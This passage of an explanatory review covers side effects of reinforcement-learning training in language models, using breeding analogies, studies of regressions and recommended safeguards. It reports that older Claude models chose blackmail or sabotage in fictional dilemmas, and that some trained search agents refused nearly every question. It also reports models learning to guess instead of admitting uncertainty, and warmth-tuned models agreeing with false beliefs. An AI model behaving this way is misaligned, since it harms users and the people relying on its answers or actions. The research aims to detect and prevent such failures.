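In this theory, copying text without preference acts like genetic drift. Chance tends to remove rare words, because a word with frequency p is missing from a batch of M words with probability (1 − p)^M. For example, a word that appears once in a million words has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from a batch of a million. We would not expect drift alone to make mentions of goblins more common.

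Selection can make these regressions more common, and later models then inherit them. Riis proves that a model trained to predict a collection of text learns the word probabilities in that text as closely as its design allows, without needing the original reward. Similarly, a new line bred from a selected flock starts with the traits that selection made more common, whether or not the breeder wants them.

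OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4. OpenAI never offered it with GPT-5.5, but that model used the words even more than GPT-5.4 had. GPT-5.5's supervised training data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins, and an unusual number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

Inheritance may be only part of the explanation. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have influenced it directly. Separating the two effects would require training another copy of the model on the same supervised data without the faulty reward.

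OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. This came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice and told the model to avoid such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Such an instruction can suppress a habit without removing it from the weights.

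### What would have revealed the goblins sooner

The first clear sign came after GPT-5.1's release, when users complained that it was overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI found the link to Nerdy only after GPT-5.4, several months later.

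Comparing word frequencies between the old and new models before release could have shown the change, but only with a large sample. If the old model mentioned goblins in 2 of every 10,000 answers and the new one in 5.5, the difference could easily be due to chance in a sample of 10,000 answers from each. With 100,000 answers from each, the expected counts are 20 and 55, a clear difference for a word chosen in advance. Searching the whole vocabulary would take even more answers, because some words will differ by chance.

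The comparison that eventually revealed the cause could have been made earliest. During training, or even before it, developers can check which features of an answer go with a higher reward. This is similar to estimating a genetic correlation before beginning selection. It shows which features are likely to spread, but developers still have to decide which of them matter. OpenAI found, for instance, that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

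### Self-training that rises and then collapses

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) defines a hidden regression more formally, treating a model's abilities as a list of test scores. A training method causes a hidden regression if it raises the target score but lowers the score on a protected ability by more than a chosen threshold. Developers therefore have to decide in advance which abilities to protect, and losses in any others go unnoticed.

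Lin trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on programming problems, rewarding only programs that passed the tests. Lin usually used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. In one 200-step run, the larger model's pass@1 rose from 25 to 81 per cent within the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero.

The main experiments consisted of ten campaigns of up to 20 steps, each normally continuing from where the last one ended. Lin compared several ways to prevent the collapse. One, called CARE, kept a record of earlier campaigns and used it to shorten or reject later ones. Another started each campaign from the best checkpoint of the previous one and stopped soon after the step at which the previous one had peaked. The table shows results for the larger model.

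| Method | Runs | Average final pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 25.0% |
| REINFORCE | 5 | 11.8% |
| REINFORCE with CARE | 5 | 13.8% |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 3 | 22.2% |
| GRPO | 5 | 20.7% |
| GRPO with early stopping | 3 | 17.0% |

Early stopping and GRPO both seemed to limit the damage, but no method's average exceeded the score before training. GRPO with early stopping beat plain GRPO in two of three runs, but in the third its score fell to zero in the last campaign. In the smaller model, CARE raised the average from 4.9 to 9.5 per cent.

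A KL penalty did not help. In a separate test of three 50-step campaigns, a model trained with a fixed penalty finished the campaigns at 7, 10 and 8 per cent, compared with 6, 75 and 22 per cent without the penalty. Lin attributes this to the penalty holding the model close to the damaged version that each new campaign started from.

The size and suddenness of the collapses are uncertain because the scores are noisy. In the ten-campaign REINFORCE runs, the best step in each campaign averaged 34.3 per cent and the last step 16.6 per cent. But the best of 20 noisy scores will usually be well above the last one even if the model's underlying performance has not changed. With a standard deviation of 9 points between steps, noise alone would produce a gap of about 17 points.

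In another experiment that raises the same doubt, Lin restarted training from three checkpoints of the 200-step run. The checkpoint saved near the peak finished its new campaign at 81 per cent, and the one saved after the collapse finished at zero. But averaged over the whole campaign, they scored 27 and 24 per cent.

Even the tests run after training gave inconsistent results. After five campaigns of REINFORCE, the larger model averaged 12.3 per cent on one set of Python problems and 41.5 per cent on another. An untrained model with 32 billion parameters scored 37.7 and 34.2 per cent on the same two sets, so a difference in difficulty doesn't explain the gap. The long run and the ten-campaign results still suggest that training often made the model worse, but the size of the decline is unclear.

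### Was anything hidden?

Pass@1 was the target, so the collapse was not a hidden regression by Lin's definition. Lin argues that narrow training also damaged other abilities without lowering the target score. The evidence for this is weak, because the main experiments tracked only pass@1 and Lin tested other abilities afterwards.

Those tests used C++ problems, and Python problems with instructions in languages other than English. Every model, including the untrained 32-billion-parameter one, scored about zero on the non-English problems, so that test could not reveal a loss. The C++ comparison has no score for the larger model before training, so it can show that gains in Python did not carry over to C++, but not that skill in C++ declined.

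The C++ results suggest that the damage was worst in Python, the task that training rewarded. Lin tested four of the models that had completed ten campaigns of REINFORCE. They solved between 0.9 and 18.1 per cent of the Python problems, and between 14.6 and 26.5 per cent of the C++ problems. The model that had almost stopped solving Python problems still solved 22.3 per cent of those in C++.

This failure is closer to the sudden fall in NVIDIA's Codeforces score than to infertility in a line of heavy chickens, which is a different kind of failure because the chickens' weight keeps rising. To catch this failure sooner, Lin would have needed frequent tests on one fixed set of problems, large enough to separate a real decline from noise. Lin suggests that falling entropy or diversity might also give a few steps' warning, but did not test this.

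A rising average score can hide losses on individual problems. In *Mitigating Capability Degradation in LLM Self-Improvement via Representation Geometry Regularization*, Tian and Long (2026) studied self-distillation, where a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information, such as a worked solution. They found that the model later failed some questions it had answered correctly early in training, even though its overall score kept rising.

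A model that improves from 60 to 70 correct answers out of 100 may have gained 10 and lost none, or gained 30 and lost 20. Counting the losses requires several answers per question, because a single attempt at each checkpoint can show a loss by chance. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of solving a problem at both checkpoints, it will succeed at the first and fail at the second 16 per cent of the time. Tian and Long reduced the losses by adding a penalty that kept the organisation of the student's internal representations close to the teacher's.

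### A decline that the score did show

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe a small run where ordinary monitoring would have been enough. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model, to follow complex instructions. Another language model scored each answer against a checklist averaging about seven requirements, and that score was the reward. Training lasted 50 steps, or five passes through 321 prompts, and they tested the model on 81 other prompts every five steps.

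The score on those 81 prompts rose from 0.756 to a peak of 0.795 at step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45. The drop below the starting score was more than three times the earlier gain. The training score also fell, from an average of 0.825 in the third pass to 0.698 in the fifth. If the model had simply memorised the training prompts, that score should have stayed high.

Entropy fell during the decline, and the average answer grew from 782 tokens in the third pass to 1,452 in the fifth. But the KL divergence from the reference policy stayed below 0.003 throughout, so a developer watching only that measure would have missed the problem.

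Stopping at step 25 would have avoided the decline, though the gain up to that point is uncertain. Rao and Callison-Burch chose that checkpoint because it scored best on the same 81 prompts they used to measure the improvement. With new answers and a different judge, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023 and was not statistically significant. This was a single run, so it cannot show how often such declines occur.

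### Learning to guess

If training gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a model that always guesses when unsure can score as well as one that says "I don't know", because "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong guess and a guess is sometimes right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most benchmarks score answers the same way. None of the technical reports and model cards they examined, from nine recent model families, included calibration, so the overconfidence described earlier could easily go unnoticed.

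On problems that have answers, refusals earn less reward on average than other responses, so training makes them rarer. Because the same weights also determine how the model responds to questions that have no answer, it may stop refusing those too. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* measures this side effect by comparing how often models refuse unanswerable questions before and after reinforcement learning.

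Researchers disagree about how general the problem is. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) contrast two studies in their survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*. Yao and colleagues found that supervised training followed by reinforcement learning could reduce hallucination (made-up answers), while either method alone tended to increase it. Li and Ng found that reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after supervised training. Results may depend on the supervised examples and on whether refusal is ever the right answer to a training problem.

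The obvious remedy is to reward refusals. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) rewards them only on unanswerable problems, where a refusal earns 1 and any other response earns 0. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

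A badly designed reward can instead make a model refuse too often. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes training search agents with a fixed reward of just 0.05 for refusing. When training started without supervised examples, the agents learned to refuse 99.9 per cent of the time. Changing the mix of training questions instead led to either too many refusals or overconfident answers.

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0.05 for a refusal, an agent should refuse only when its chance of answering correctly is below 5 per cent. But GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which can make a tiny reward as influential as a large one. If one of eight rollouts refuses and the other seven are wrong, the refusal has an advantage of about +2.65, the same as a single correct answer would have among seven wrong ones. An agent that seldom succeeds at first may therefore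 learn to refuse before it learns to search, and once it always refuses, it no longer samples any correct answers to learn from.

### When other abilities survive or improve

Reinforcement learning does not always damage unrewarded abilities, and it often seems to do less harm than supervised training. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in Llama and Qwen models on tasks covering instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and improved the target task at least as much.

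Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training text comes from. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own outputs, while supervised training trains it to imitate text from another source, which may be very unlike its own. The KL penalty and the method of estimating advantages did not explain the difference.

*RL's Razor* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by measuring how far training moves a model. The KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task predicted forgetting. Methods that trained on the model's own outputs reached the same performance with a much smaller divergence, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers.

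These studies compare reinforcement learning with supervised training, so they do not show that thousands of steps are harmless. A long run may move a model much further, especially if developers keep replacing the reference policy. A small divergence also does not guarantee that training is going well, as the Autorubric run shows.

Reinforcement learning can undo some of the damage from earlier training. Hu and colleagues review experiments in which supervised training made models worse on unfamiliar problems and later reinforcement learning restored part of the lost performance. It could not restore all of it when the model had badly overfitted the supervised examples.

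Side effects can also be useful. Older Claude models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. To address this, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude Sonnet 4 to give users thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas the users faced. The training improved the model's behaviour when it had to act in a dilemma itself, as well as its results on a broader alignment assessment.

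The researchers also trained the model on scenarios very similar to the test. About 10,000 examples of good behaviour reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the responses explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with more data to about 1 per cent. Training on the advice data produced the same improvement with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. Training on the test-like scenarios did not reduce misconduct in separate audits, so it made the test less useful for detecting the misconduct that remained.

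Most of these experiments used supervised training, but the improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues also report that adding tool definitions to reinforcement learning for harmlessness made the model behave better in tests where it acted with tools, even though the tools were of no use for the training tasks.

*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) tested OpenAI's claim that rewarding traits such as truthfulness improves behaviour in other areas. After 100 steps, GPT-OSS-20B improved in areas the training data did not cover and on other alignment tests. The effect was much weaker in other models, perhaps because the training data was not good enough for them or they had less room to improve.

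The starting model may also influence which side effects appear. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of values, then gave both the same alignment training. The models adopted different values. A breeder would likewise expect the same selection to have different side effects in populations with different genetic correlations. In the fly experiments, some side effects were beneficial at first but later reversed, so 100 steps may be too few to show whether a helpful side effect will last.

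### Trade-offs, neglect and instability

In the bacteria, the timing of losses helped to distinguish trade-offs from neglect, but none of the language-model studies tracked side effects closely enough to use timing this way. The remaining clue is whether training on the affected ability prevents the loss, which should be easier if the cause is neglect than if it is a trade-off.

The goblin habit arose because the reward favoured creature words along with a playful style, not because of neglect. A better reward could have avoided this association, since a model can be playful without mentioning goblins.

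Active pressure also reduces refusals, because an ordinary reward gives nothing for saying "I don't know". But the loss can be corrected much as a loss from neglect should be. If a model can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong, it should be able to learn to refuse those while losing few correct answers, which fits the good results from moderate rewards. A model that cannot tell them apart has to give up more correct answers to avoid wrong ones.

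Claude's misconduct in fictional dilemmas is closer to neglect, though it may not have been a loss. Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was that safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat and had not prepared the model to act with tools. Neither explanation fits the collapses in the programming and Autorubric runs, because the rewarded ability itself got worse. Unstable training is a more likely cause.

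### Safeguards

Protected test sets are the most general safeguard. Developers should keep them out of training and not use them to choose checkpoints. The tests need to cover behaviour that the reward does not measure, and the starting model must score well enough for a loss to be detectable. Even then, small losses are easy to miss. If a model scores about 80 per cent on 1,000 questions, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points, so an observed drop of two points could be due to chance. With 10,000 questions, the standard error is up to about 0.6 points.

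Standard benchmarks can miss regressions. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks where mistakes matter, and they agreed with false beliefs more often, but their scores on standard benchmarks did not fall.

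Rehearsal means mixing training on other abilities into the run, for example by adding questions that the model should refuse. It resembles culling the least fertile flies. Rehearsal protects only the abilities that developers include, and pushing too hard can replace one failure with another, as happened with the search agents.

Early stopping helps against a late collapse. It would have worked in the Autorubric run and probably would have helped in Lin's. It cannot prevent a side effect that grows with the reward from the start, as the goblins apparently did. By the time such an effect is obvious, stopping would mean giving up much of the gain.

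Some changes become clear only over several model generations. Developers can look for them by giving an old and a new model the same prompts, much as the Illinois breeders grew old and new maize seed side by side. This is harder for outsiders because companies can replace a model without changing its name, as Xiaomi did in September 2026 to reduce repetition. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest models and recommend recording the exact model version and date for every test.

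Audits should cover training data as well as models. Restoring an old checkpoint removes a habit from the weights, but the habit can return if later training uses text that an affected model wrote. Developers need to record which model produced each training example so that they can remove those from affected models before training the next model.
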